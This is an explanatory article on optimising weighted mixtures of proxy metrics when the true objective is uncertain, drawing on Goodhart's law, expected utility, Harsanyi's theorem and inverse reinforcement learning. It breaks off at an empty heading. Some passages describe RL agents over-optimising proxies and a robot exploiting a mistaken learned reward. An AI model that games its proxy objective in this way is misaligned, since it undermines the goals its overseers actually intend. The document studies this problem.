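# Optimising a mixture of proxy metrics when the true objective is uncertain

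## What does it mean to optimise a mixture of proxies?

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that an agent maximises in place of what it cares about. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the examples of test scores for education, step counts for health, and gross domestic product for welfare. Each proxy is related to its goal but leaves part of it out. Under Goodhart's law, a metric also tends to stop tracking the goal once someone makes it a target. An agent that distrusts each of its metrics can combine several into one score and maximise that. University rankings and many bonus schemes combine metrics in this way.

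"Agent" here means anything that chooses between options, whether a person, a company or a computer program. Its true objective is what it cares about, written as a function that scores outcomes. The agent can neither state this function in full nor measure it, which is why it needs proxies at all. Suppose it has k of them, m1 to mk. The usual mixture is a weighted sum:

M = w1·m1 + w2·m2 + … + wk·mk

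The numbers w1 to wk are the weights, and optimising the mixture means picking the available option with the highest M. Weights act as exchange rates. If w1 is twice w2, the agent will trade up to two units of m2 for one unit of m1. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of options, so most people choose non-negative weights that add up to 1. The right weights also depend on the units, so someone who starts counting steps in thousands has to multiply the weight on steps by a thousand to keep making the same choices.

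A mixture in commercial use comes from online experiments, in which a company shows a change in its product to one random group of customers, withholds it from another, and compares the two. A subscription service such as Netflix wants to know whether the change keeps people subscribed. Most changes move retention so little that only a very large experiment can detect the effect, while engagement (how much people use the service) reacts more visibly. Winston Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, therefore scores each change as

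a × (estimated effect on the proxy) + (1 − a) × (estimated effect on the goal)

with a between 0 and 1. The company launches the change if the score is significantly above zero. Chou describes an application of the method to a programme of experiments at Netflix.

Neth distinguishes several ways a proxy can differ from the true objective. It may cover only some of the features that matter. It may cover all of them but with too simple a formula, as when the true objective is αx + βy and an agent who has no idea of α and β uses x + y. Or it may measure something that has no value in itself but correlates with what is valued. An agent that optimises a mixture M is still optimising a proxy, because M is also a measurable score that stands in for the objective, and it can differ from the objective in the same ways.

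### Rival candidates, noisy readings and components

The formula for M has the same form wherever people use it, but the reasons for using it depend on how the metrics relate to the objective.

Suppose a supply teacher learns that the class has a test tomorrow but can't tell from a note whether it is in spelling or arithmetic. The spelling mark and the arithmetic mark are rival candidates: one of them is all that matters, and the teacher doesn't know which. The natural weights are the teacher's credences, meaning the probabilities that each is the real target, say 0.6 for spelling and 0.4 for arithmetic. M is then the expected mark on tomorrow's test. If a full lesson on either subject adds 10 points to the mark in that subject and half a lesson adds 5, a lesson on spelling alone gains 6 points in expectation and an even split gains 5, so a teacher who maximises the mixture teaches only spelling.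 The forum post *When Goodharting is optimal* describes a robot in the same position. One candidate reward function rewards every turn spent at one end of a short track, the other rewards every turn at the opposite end, and the robot does best to go to the more likely end and stay there. With rival candidates, then, the case for mixing comes from decision theory, and the mixture can recommend exactly what the most likely metric would recommend alone. The case also depends on the true objective being among the candidates, and the post treats ensuring this as probably the most important problem to solve.

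Someone who averages the readings from three cheap bathroom scales has a different problem, because there is one true weight and each scale gives a noisy reading of it. Psychologists use the same idea in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire whose nine items, each scored from 0 to 3, add up to a total between 0 and 27. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* (Franklin, Peasgood and Tennant, 2025) explains that, on the usual view, depression exists whether or not anyone measures it, and it causes the answers. Measurement theorists call such a model reflective. Dropping an item makes the measurement somewhat less accurate but doesn't change what is being measured. The case for mixing is statistical here, since errors in different directions partly cancel. How much each reading counts should therefore depend on its accuracy and not on values, and if one scale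 were very accurate, the other two would add almost nothing.

Suppose an education ministry judges schools half on reading and half on arithmetic. These are components of a good education, and the score could be wrong even if both were measured perfectly. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, points out that such a score gives science, art and physical education a weight of 0%. Health economists face the same issue with the EQ-5D, a questionnaire on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Franklin and colleagues think these five dimensions more plausibly make up health-related quality of life than result from it. Measurement theorists call a model formative when the components make up the thing being measured. Without mobility, the questionnaire would measure something else. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite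 measurement models in social science research*, adds that changing the weights in a score built from components also changes what the score means. The case for mixing components therefore rests on what the agent values. The weights express importance, and measuring reading more precisely doesn't make up for leaving out art. Manheim adds that even a crude measure of a neglected part can be worth having. Counting the hours spent in art classes would at least reduce the pressure to abolish them.

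It can be hard to know which of these situations one is in. The symptoms listed in the PHQ-9 could be seen as results of depression or as what defines it, and Franklin and colleagues treat these views as competing hypotheses. Data alone often cannot decide between them. Kruasom warns that items can correlate because they share wording or a method of collection. Models that give the items quite different roles can also fit the same data equally well. A researcher who mistakes components for noisy readings will throw out those that correlate weakly with the rest, and may end up with a very reliable measure of something narrower than its name implies. The supply teacher who mistakes rival candidates for components, and splits the lesson because "both subjects matter", loses a point in expectation.

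Real mixtures can also combine the types. In Chou's case, the retention estimate is a noisy measure of the goal, while the engagement estimate is a much less noisy measure of a different quantity. In Chou's simulations, with 1,000 users in each group, the variance of the noise is about three times the variance of the true effects for the goal, but only a twentieth of it for the proxy. The true effects on the two metrics have a 0.8 correlation in the baseline simulation. Neither metric dominates the other at that sample size, and the best weight on the proxy falls to zero only as the experiment grows without limit.

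### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's paraphrase. According to Manheim, the social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have had the idea before Goodhart. None of these formulations explains why the metric fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms of failure, which often occur together.

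The **regressional** effect arises when the metric equals the goal plus random noise. An agent that picks high-scoring options selects partly for merit and partly for lucky noise, so their true values tend to be lower than their scores. If merit and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an option that scores ten points above average is on average only five points better than average. *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses basketball as an example. Height helps, but the best player is 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. Every inexact metric has this effect. It is also the mildest of the four, because an agent facing only this effect should still choose the option with the highest score, but expect its true value to be lower than that score.

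**Extremal.** The agent learned how the metric relates to the goal under ordinary conditions, but very high scores occur under unusual ones. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Sometimes the relationship the agent learned was a simplification that held only roughly, over the range it had observed. In other cases, such as Wadlow's, a different process produces the extreme scores.

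**Causal.** Grades correlate with learning because learning produces grades. A teacher who raises the grades in the records changes the metric without improving learning, and makes the grades useless for telling who learned anything.

A proxy can fail in an **adversarial** way when other people with their own goals respond to the metric. The British authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, which led some people to breed cobras to kill and left more cobras than before the reward.

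Regressional and extremal failures can occur when an agent only selects among existing options. A causal failure requires the agent to intervene in the system, and an adversarial one requires another agent. Manheim and Garrabrant build their models for a single metric and remark that several metrics together follow similar dynamics, as one would expect, since M is also a metric. Mixing may not help equally against all four failures. Averaging over metrics reduces independent noise, but an employee paid on M has as much reason to game M as he had to game m1.

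Researchers disagree about how much damage to expect. With regressional failure alone, the agent still gains, but less than it hoped. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) are concerned with a worse regime, in which further gains on the proxy go with losses on the true objective, possibly without limit. They argue that this is plausibly the default when developers optimise general-purpose AI systems very hard, and that nobody can predict where the losses will begin. Manheim and Garrabrant make the weaker claim that how much these effects matter depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy. A very small example shows both the helpful and the harmful regime.

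### Happiness and beauty

Neth works with a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020 and illustrates it with a world that has only two features, x (happiness, say) and y (beauty). Neither can fall below 0. Resources are limited, so that the agent can reach only those combinations for which

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

and the true objective is the plain sum x + y. The powers of two make each feature more expensive the more of it there already is: going from 3 to 4 units of happiness uses up 8 units of the budget, and going from 0 to 1 uses up only one.

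The true value is highest when x = y. Once the agent has used the whole budget, a small increase in x reduces y by 2^x/2^y times as much. If x is larger than y, the agent loses more than one unit of beauty for each further unit of happiness, so it would do better to reduce x and increase y. The same argument applies with x and y swapped. Setting x = y gives 2 · 2^x = 20, so x = y ≈ 3.32 and the true value is about 6.64.

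Suppose next that beauty is hard to measure and the agent maximises x alone. It starts at x = 3, y = 3 with some of the budget unspent and gives up beauty only when it has to.

| Happiness (x, the proxy) | Beauty (y) | True value (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first the proxy works well. The agent uses the slack in its budget to increase happiness (x) and comes within a tenth of a unit of the best possible result. After that, each further gain in happiness takes away proportionally more beauty (y), and the last step adds only 0.08 of happiness for the loss of a whole unit of beauty. The agent has over-optimised, which means it has pushed the proxy past the point where the true objective starts to fall, and it finishes with 4.25 when 6.64 was possible. The whole loss comes from the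 one component that the proxy ignores, which Neth calls an unmentioned feature, since the example involves no noise or gaming. How much of the loss a mixture of x and y would recover depends on the weights.

Whether maximising x does harm depends on where the agent starts. Neth points out that if it starts at x = 2, y = 2, where the true value is 4, going all the way to the corner still leaves it slightly better off than doing nothing. Stopping at x = 4, y = 2 would have been better still, with a true value of 6, but the agent cannot tell this from x alone. The lower limit on y also matters, because without it x could keep rising from 4.25 towards about 4.32 while beauty (y) and the true value fell without bound.

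## Why would an uncertain agent maximise a weighted average?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose under uncertainty. The agent gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products, then picks the option with the highest total. The uncertainty is usually about facts, such as tomorrow's weather. The case for maximising a weighted average of candidate objectives comes from treating uncertainty about the true objective in the same way.

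Suppose the candidates are u1 to uk, and the agent's credences in them, p1 to pk, add up to 1. An option a is worth u1(a) if the first candidate is the true objective, u2(a) if the second is, and so on. Its expected value is therefore

EV(a) = p1·u1(a) + p2·u2(a) + … + pk·uk(a)

The expected value of the true objective is the mixture M with the agent's credences as its weights, so the agent chooses exactly as it would if it were certain that M was its objective. It need not believe that M is its objective. The teacher, for example, knows that tomorrow's test is in only one subject. The argument assumes that the candidate objectives are in comparable units and that the true objective is one of them.

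An uncertain agent would maximise the average, rather than another summary such as the median, because of what utility numbers mean. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain this with fruit. Suppose you like bananas most and coconuts least. The utility of a strawberry is the probability s at which you would be indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that gives you a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise. A utility of 0.7 means "as good as a 70% chance of the best outcome", so averaging utilities amounts to adding up chances of the best outcome. The construction works for anyone who can compare any two gambles, compares them transitively, doesn't reverse a preference when both gambles gain the same chance of a third prize (Independence), and regards no prize as so good or so bad that even the slightest chance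 of it outweighs everything else (Continuity).

### The average and the most probable objective

In the earlier example, a full lesson on either subject added 10 points to the mark in that subject. Suppose the teacher could also spend the lesson on exam technique, which adds 7 points to the mark whichever subject is tested.

| Lesson | Gain if the test is in spelling (credence 0.6) | Gain if it is in arithmetic (credence 0.4) | Average |
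|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Exam technique | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A teacher who prepares for the more probable test teaches spelling. A teacher who maximises the weighted average teaches exam technique, even though it isn't the best lesson for either test. This teacher knows that a better lesson exists, but not which one it is. Exam technique scores 3 points less than the best lesson whichever test is set. Spelling is the best lesson with probability 0.6 and scores 10 points less than the best with probability 0.4, so it falls short by 4 points on average. Exam technique has the highest average as long as the probability the teacher assigns to the spelling test is between 0.3 and 0.7.

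In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Stuart Armstrong calls the first teacher's method, which optimises only the most probable objective, "maximum likelihood maximisation". He argues that maximising the probability-weighted sum is generally better. His robot has a credence of 50.1% in the left-hand reward function and 49.9% in the right-hand one. When it can only go left or right, both methods send it left. He then adds a square that gives 0.7 per turn under the left-hand function and 0.5 under the right-hand one. The robot's average there is about 0.60, against 0.501 at the left end, so it should go to the new square even though the left-hand function remains more probable. Armstrong adds that people often get away with the simpler method because the most probable objective and the average objective are almost identical when the only problem is modest random error in the metric.

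The most probable objective can also be a very bad guide. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) describes a choice between "stay", which always gives a reward of 0, and "switch", which gives 1 in one possible world and −c in another. It shows that always switching can be the best policy with a probability arbitrarily close to 1 and still do worse on average than choosing at random. If the bad world has a probability of 1% and c is 200, switching loses about 1 per turn on average and tossing a coin loses half as much. Staying loses nothing, although it has only a 1% chance of being the best policy.

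One complaint about maximising the average is that, in the original left-or-right problem, the robot spends no turns on the right-hand reward function even when it gives that function a credence of 49.9%. Armstrong answers by imagining an agent that cares only about the right-hand end and doesn't yet know whether its reward function will be the more or the less probable of the two. This agent would want the robot to commit to one end, because a robot that moves back and forth wastes turns in the middle. It would object only after learning that its function had the 49.9% credence. This answer assumes that the agent's function has a fair chance of being the more probable one. If the robot's way of forming credences penalises complicated objectives and the true objective is complicated, that objective starts at a disadvantage, and Armstrong thinks it would then be foolish to trust the average.

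### From single choices to sequences of actions

Most agents make many choices in a row. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies such choices, an agent moves through a series of states and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones usually counting for less, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

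Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a program that tries to infer an expert's reward function from the expert's behaviour. That behaviour usually fits many reward functions, so their method produces a probability distribution over them. They prove that the program should follow the optimal policy for the mean of that distribution.

The proof rests on the fact that return is linear in reward. Let w(s) be the number of visits that a policy is expected to make to state s, with later visits discounted. The return under a reward function R is the sum of w(s)·R(s) over all states. The visits depend on the policy and on how the world works, but not on R. Averaging over the possible reward functions therefore leaves every w(s) as it was and replaces R(s) by its mean:

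E[Σ w(s)·R(s)] = Σ w(s)·E[R(s)]

Suppose the three lessons are rooms, and each turn in a room earns the reward listed in the table for that lesson. A robot that spends nA, nB and nC turns in them collects 10nA + 7nC under the first objective and 10nB + 7nC under the second. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 6nA + 4nB + 7nC, which is what the robot would collect if the rewards per turn were 6, 4 and 7. Suppose also that the robot has ten turns, and that the first room is one turn's walk away and the third is five. Going to the first room yields 9 × 6 = 54 and going to the third yields 5 × 7 = 35, so the nearer room is better despite its lower average. The robot needs to average the rewards only once, and can then use ordinary planning to account for the distances.

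This saves a great deal of computation, because the program doesn't have to compare policies under thousands of candidate functions. Ramachandran and Amir sample reward functions from the distribution, average them, and solve a single planning problem. The resulting policy also minimises average regret, where regret is how far the agent falls short of what it could have achieved had it known the true reward. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives this regret result from the same linearity.

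Ramachandran and Amir's proof assumes a finite number of states. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) extended it to infinite state spaces, provided rewards are bounded and the agent either discounts the future or stops after a fixed number of steps. Without some such condition, the return may be infinite, and swapping the order of averaging and summing may change the answer. They also applied the idea by training a model to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using 1,280 simulated robot tasks with known rewards. The model was trained to minimise squared error, so it learns to predict the mean reward.

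In the harder of the two robot tasks, the robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the goal. On a scale where 0 is the starting distance and 1 is the goal, robots trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, robots trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and three methods that imitate the demonstrations scored 0 or less. When the training data left out regions that the robot later explored, the model sometimes predicted high rewards in the wrong places, which the robot could exploit. The theorem guarantees the best policy for the agent's actual average, so a policy trained on a wrong estimate of that average may not be the best one.

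### Harsanyi's theorem

The argument from credences doesn't apply to components such as the education ministry's reading and arithmetic, because the ministry values both and has no credences to use as weights. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum from different premises. He was combining the well-being of different people into a judgement about what is good overall, but the mathematics is the same with objectives in place of people.

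As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present it, the theorem has two premises. The first is that each objective and the combined score all rank gambles by expected utility. The second, Ex-Ante Pareto, is that if one gamble is at least as good as another under every objective, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better under at least one objective, it is better overall. If both premises hold, the combined score must be a weighted sum of the individual scores.

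Their proof is short enough to give here. Rescale two objectives so that each runs from 0 at worst to 1 at best, and write (a, s) for an outcome that scores a on the first and s on the second. Set the combined score to 0 at (0, 0) and to 1 at (1, 1), and call it w at (1, 0) and v at (0, 1). Now compare two coin tosses:

- Heads gives (a, s) and tails gives (0, 0).
- Heads gives (a, 0) and tails gives (0, s).

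Both tosses have an expected score of a/2 on the first objective and s/2 on the second, so by Ex-Ante Pareto they are equally good overall. The combined score of (a, s) must therefore be the combined score of (a, 0) plus that of (0, s). But (a, 0) is exactly as good, under both objectives, as a gamble that gives (1, 0) with probability a and (0, 0) otherwise, which is worth a·w. In the same way (0, s) is worth s·v. Hence

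combined score of (a, s) = w·a + v·s

The theorem gives another reason to use a sum, one that doesn't depend on credences, but it doesn't determine w or v. It also applies to utilities, not raw metrics. If the tenth thousand steps in a day improve someone's health less than the first thousand, the agent has to convert step counts to utilities before adding them to other terms.

Critics have attacked both premises. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention philosophers who accept the Pareto principle for certain outcomes but not for gambles, and others who reject the Independence axiom. If a = s = 1 in the two coin tosses, the first toss gives full marks on both objectives or on neither, and the second gives full marks on exactly one. A ministry that thinks reading is of little use without arithmetic will prefer the first toss, and so will an agent that multiplies the two scores. For rival candidates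 this preference makes no sense, because only one score will count, and either toss gives a 50% chance of full marks on it. Harsanyi's second premise is therefore hardest to deny for rival candidates, but credences already supply a mixture there. The theorem was meant to help with components, where the premise is easiest to deny.

Small departures from the premise change the result little. Nascimento (2025) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that a combined utility that violates the Pareto conditions by no more than a given margin lies within half that margin of some weighted sum. Strict priorities are a larger departure, because an agent that uses the second metric only to break ties on the first violates Continuity. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves a counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning and uses it to show that, except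 in a few degenerate cases, no single reward function can express such priorities.

The proof also uses the same probabilities for everyone. This is fine for one agent with one set of beliefs, but metrics often come from people who disagree about the facts. Suppose one manager is 90% sure that demand will rise and another is 90% sure that it will fall. If their agent serves the first manager's objective when demand rises and the second's when it falls, each manager expects to get their way with probability 0.9, compared with 0.5 if the agent tossed a coin to choose an objective. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) concludes that a sum with fixed weights is a bad idea in such cases. According to *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), the weight on each person's objective should shift with how well that person's beliefs predicted what the agent has since observed. If everyone's beliefs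 agree, the weights stay constant and the result is Harsanyi's formula.

### An agent that knows only that its proxy is imperfect

In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong considers an agent with a single proxy, V. He calls the true objective U and writes W for the difference U − V. If the agent considers every possible error W exactly as likely as its opposite, −W, the errors cancel in the average. The mean of U is then V, and the agent maximises V as if the proxy were perfect. Doubts about the proxy change an expected-utility maximiser's behaviour only if the possible errors don't average to zero.

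People who worry about Goodhart's law usually have such a direction in mind. Armstrong's example is a factory whose owner wants nails, while the agent that runs it maximises the number of straight pieces of metal. They expect the maximiser of V to do worse by U than some default policy would. Written out and rearranged, this says that

E(W | default) − E(W | maximise V) > E(V | maximise V) − E(V | default)

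The right-hand side can't be negative, since no policy scores higher on V than the one that maximises V. If that side is positive, the condition rules out more than half of the possible errors, because W and −W can never both satisfy it. The agent should now maximise V plus the average of the remaining errors, which generally isn't zero. Armstrong concludes that even this seemingly trivial knowledge dramatically reduces the Goodhart effect, but adds that this knowledge isn't enough to find a good U.

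"Dramatically" seems too strong. One commenter objects that if W could be almost anything, the agent will just find another policy that scores very high on V. For example, suppose the default scores 0 on V, the V-maximising policy 10, and a slightly different policy 9.9, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 5. If the agent learns that the V-maximising policy is worse than the default, its estimate for that policy falls from 10 to about 3.4, and its estimate for the default rises from 0 to about 6.6. Its estimate for the third policy is still 9.9, so it chooses that one. The reply to the commenter was that a single bit of information can't help much. For the knowledge to help, the agent must also have some other reason to believe that similar policies fail in similar ways.

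### Learning before acting

A fixed average is the right target only for an agent that will never learn more about its objective. In a comment on *When Goodharting is optimal*, Rohin Shah argued that if the agent can gather information about the true reward, optimising either the most likely reward or the expected reward is almost always worse than gathering that information, and Armstrong agreed.

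Suppose the supply teacher can ring the school office and ask. The teacher would then give the right lesson and gain 10 points, instead of the 7 from exam technique, so the call is worth making if it takes up less than 3 points' worth of lesson time. A colleague whose guess is right 80% of the time, whichever subject it is, still raises the expected gain to 8. A colleague who is right only 60% of the time is no use, because the teacher should teach exam technique whatever the colleague guesses.

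The reduction to the mean reward fails here because it assumes that the visits w(s) don't depend on the true reward. After the phone call, the visits do depend on it, since the teacher teaches spelling exactly when spelling is the test. A planner that averaged the two objectives beforehand would see a 60% chance of a lesson worth 6 and a 40% chance of a lesson worth 4, so it would value the whole plan at 5.2 points, when the plan's real expected value is 10.

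Waiting can be valuable for the same reason. If the school announces the subject at noon, the teacher should hold the lesson in the afternoon, even though every lesson has the same average value at either time. A teacher who only revises their credences at noon, without having planned for the announcement, may already have used up the lesson in the morning. An agent that maximises expected utility handles these cases correctly if it averages over complete plans, including those whose later steps depend on what it discovers, but goes wrong if it averages the objectives first and plans afterwards.

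An agent that intends to learn therefore needs the whole distribution over objectives, not just the mean. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the spread of the distribution shows where the expert has given no demonstrations, and so where to collect more data. An expert who can see everything relevant never needs to look anything up, so a program that copies the expert won't learn to look things up either, even if it sees much less. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) tries to correct this by inferring a distribution over rewards and adding a prior assumption about the penalty for exploring, which the expert's behaviour doesn't reveal.

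Learning more about the true reward function stops being useful once it would no longer change what the agent does, even though the agent may still not know which reward function is the true one. The proof in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* implies a test for this. If the policy that is best for the mean reward has zero average regret in every environment the agent might face, it is also optimal under every reward function that the agent still considers possible.

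## When does mixing change the best choice?

For the supply teacher, the same lesson scored best on both the mixture and the most probable metric until exam technique became an option, though the credences never changed. Whether a mixture changes the best choice therefore depends on which combinations of scores the agent can achieve, as well as on the weights.

Some options are wasteful because another option scores higher on one metric and no lower on any other. The remaining options make up the Pareto frontier, where raising one metric always means lowering another. With two metrics, the frontier is a curve or a row of points on a graph with one metric on each axis. Whether mixing changes the best choice depends largely on whether the frontier is straight, bulges outwards or curves inwards.

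### Dividing a budget

Suppose an agent has a fixed budget and two rival candidates, with credence p in the first. It spends a share s of the budget on the first and the rest on the second. If each metric rises in proportion to the money spent on it, the mixture is

M = p·s + (1 − p)·(1 − s)

Moving 1% of the budget from the second metric to the first adds 0.01p to M and subtracts 0.01(1 − p), however much the first metric already has. At p = 0.51 every such move increases M, so the agent spends the whole budget on the first metric. At p = 0.49 it spends the whole budget on the second. Both are corner solutions, which are optima that put everything into one metric. At exactly p = 0.5, all divisions are equally good.

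Many people find this hard to accept. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a moral theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. Suppose that under each theory, a dollar given to the favoured cause is worth five times as much as a dollar given to the other. If she gives h percent to health, the expected value is 0.6(100 + 4h) + 0.4(500 − 4h) = 260 + 0.8h. This is 340 if she gives everything to health and 308 if she divides the money 60/40. Lloyd nevertheless finds the 60/40 division intuitively right, and defends an alternative to maximising expected value that recommends it.

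Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, discuss a similar donor. They point out that maximising expected value can justify dividing the donation if returns diminish for at least one of the causes. They also examine a method that treats the moral theories as parties to a negotiation. This method can recommend a 60/40 division even with linear returns, but it then ranks that division equally with a lottery that gives the whole sum to one cause or the other at 60/40 odds. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their donation would be just as happy with the lottery. If they are right, such people are treating the returns as diminishing, in which case a weighted average can also recommend a division.

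Suppose, then, that quadrupling the money spent on a metric only doubles its score, so that a share s yields a score of √s. The agent maximises p·√s + (1 − p)·√(1 − s). It should keep moving money until the last bit adds equally to M in either use, which happens when p/√s = (1 − p)/√(1 − s). Solving for s gives

s = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

At p = 0.51 the first metric gets about 52% of the budget. The next table compares this with other kinds of returns.

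| Score from a share s | Share at p = 0.51 | Share at p = 0.6 | Share at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s (linear) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| s^0.9 | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| √s | 52% | 69% | 99% |
| log s | 51% | 60% | 90% |

If returns diminish only slightly, as in the second row, the agent is close to a corner solution even at a credence of 0.6. In the special case of logarithmic returns, each metric's share equals its credence, so an expected-value maximiser would choose Lloyd's 60/40 division.

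The benefit of dividing the budget also depends on the credences, and is very small when the agent is nearly sure of its objective. With square-root returns and p = 0.51, the best division has an expected score of 0.71, against 0.51 for spending everything on the first metric. At p = 0.9, the two expected scores are 0.906 and 0.900.

The logarithmic case also works for components. Suppose an agent shops for a household that values amounts A and B of two goods at 3·log A + 6·log B. Whatever the prices, it should spend a third of the budget on the first good and two thirds on the second. If the agent thinks the coefficients are 0.2 and 1.2, it spends only a seventh on the first good. This is as bad for the household as losing 11% of its budget, which seems mild for an agent that has the ratio of the coefficients wrong by a factor of three. Spending only 1% on the first good is much worse, equivalent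 to losing 60% of the budget, and the loss in value grows without limit as that share approaches zero.

### Why weights cannot reach a hollow

On the graph of the frontier, all points with the same value of M lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising M means moving this line outwards as far as possible while it still touches the achievable region. If the frontier bulges outwards, the line touches it at a single point, and changing the weights moves that point gradually along the curve. If the frontier is straight, the line touches it at one end, or along its whole length when the slopes match.

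An agent that maximises a weighted average of the metrics never chooses an option in the middle of an inward-curving stretch of the frontier. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two metrics. No option beats another on both, and someone who wants a balance may well prefer the third. But the third option's weighted average is always 4, while the better of the other two always scores at least 5, because one of the two weights must be at least a half.

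The general proof is similar. If an option C lies in a hollow between A and B, some point D on the straight line from A to B beats C on both metrics. The value of M at D lies between its values at A and B, so A or B scores at least as high as D, and therefore higher than C. This holds for any non-negative weights that add up to 1.

*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on engineering design, states the corresponding positive result. If the region made up of all achievable combinations of scores and everything worse than them has no hollows, then every point on the frontier is optimal for some choice of weights. In many engineering problems the region does have hollows, and no weights will recover the parts of the frontier that lie in them. Scoring rules other than a sum can reach those parts, as *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning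 Based on Decomposition* (2023) explains for a rule based on the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point.

Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, compared the two shapes numerically, trying 99 pairs of weights, from 0.01 to 0.99, on two artificial frontiers. The scores run from 0 to 1 and stand for things an engineer wants to reduce, such as mass and drag. On the inward-curving frontier, the weighted sum chose only the two ends, switching from one to the other as the weights changed. The balanced design on that frontier scores about 0.56 on both criteria, so its weighted sum is about 0.56 for any weights, while the weighted sum of the better end is always 0.5 or less.

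On the other frontier, the weighted sum chose some designs in between, but many of its choices were still at or near the ends. Frommann's formula for the curve implies that 52 of the 99 weights select an end exactly. A frontier that bulges outward can therefore still produce corner solutions, depending on how lopsided the weights are and how steep the curve is where it meets the axes.

An agent that can choose between options by tossing a coin can replace a hollow with a straight line of expected scores. In the example with three options, tossing a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives an expected score of 5 on both metrics, which beats (4, 4). But a maximiser of M has no reason to prefer the coin toss to the better of those two options.

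*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same geometry for an agent that acts over many steps in a world with finitely many states and actions. The possible policies, including random ones, form a solid with flat faces. Expected return is linear on this solid, so some corner, which corresponds to a policy without randomness, is always optimal. As the reward function changes gradually, the best policy can stay the same for a while and then jump to another corner.

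Karwowski and colleagues built each proxy as (1 − t) times the true reward plus t times another randomly chosen reward. In 19.3% of their experiments, optimising the proxy harder eventually lowered the true reward. They attribute this to the proxy moving far enough from the true reward that the best policy jumps to a different corner. A slight increase in the weight on the wrong metric can therefore change the agent's choice completely, even if smaller weights had no effect on it.

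### Happiness and beauty with a weighted sum

The frontier in Neth's example, 2^x + 2^y = 20, bulges outwards because each further unit of happiness (x) or beauty (y) costs more, whereas in the budget problem each further dollar achieved less. Suppose the agent can now measure both features and maximises

M = a·x + (1 − a)·y

At the best point, the last bit of the budget adds the same amount to M whether the agent spends it on happiness or on beauty. A small increase in x uses an amount of the budget proportional to 2^x, and likewise for y, so the condition is a/2^x = (1 − a)/2^y. Combining this with the budget gives 2^x = 20a and 2^y = 20(1 − a). Neither feature can be negative, so both numbers must be at least 1, and the solution applies only when a is between 0.05 and 0.95. Outside that range, the agent chooses a corner, where one feature is zero.

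| Weight on happiness (a) | Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | True value (x + y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.6 | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 0.7 | 3.81 | 2.58 | 6.39 |
| 0.8 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.9 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 1 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Even badly chosen weights do better than a single proxy here. Counting happiness nine times as much as beauty gives a true value of 5.17, compared with 4.25 for happiness alone. An agent that maximises only x passes through several of these points on its way to the corner, so adding some weight on y acts like a stopping rule. If the agent starts at x = 3, y = 3, where the true value is 6, any weight between 0.2 and 0.8 raises the true value, while a weight of 0.9 lowers it.

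The same calculation applies if happiness and beauty are rival candidates for the true objective and a is the agent's credence that only happiness matters. At a credence of 0.6, the mixture leads to x = 3.58 and y = 3, with an expected score of 0.6 × 3.58 + 0.4 × 3 ≈ 3.35. Maximising happiness alone has an expected score of 0.6 × 4.25 ≈ 2.55. By mixing, the agent gives up 0.66 if happiness is the objective and gains 3 if beauty is. It should ignore beauty only if its credence in happiness is at least 0.95, whereas with linear returns and costs, a credence of 0.51 was enough.

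### Armstrong's robot

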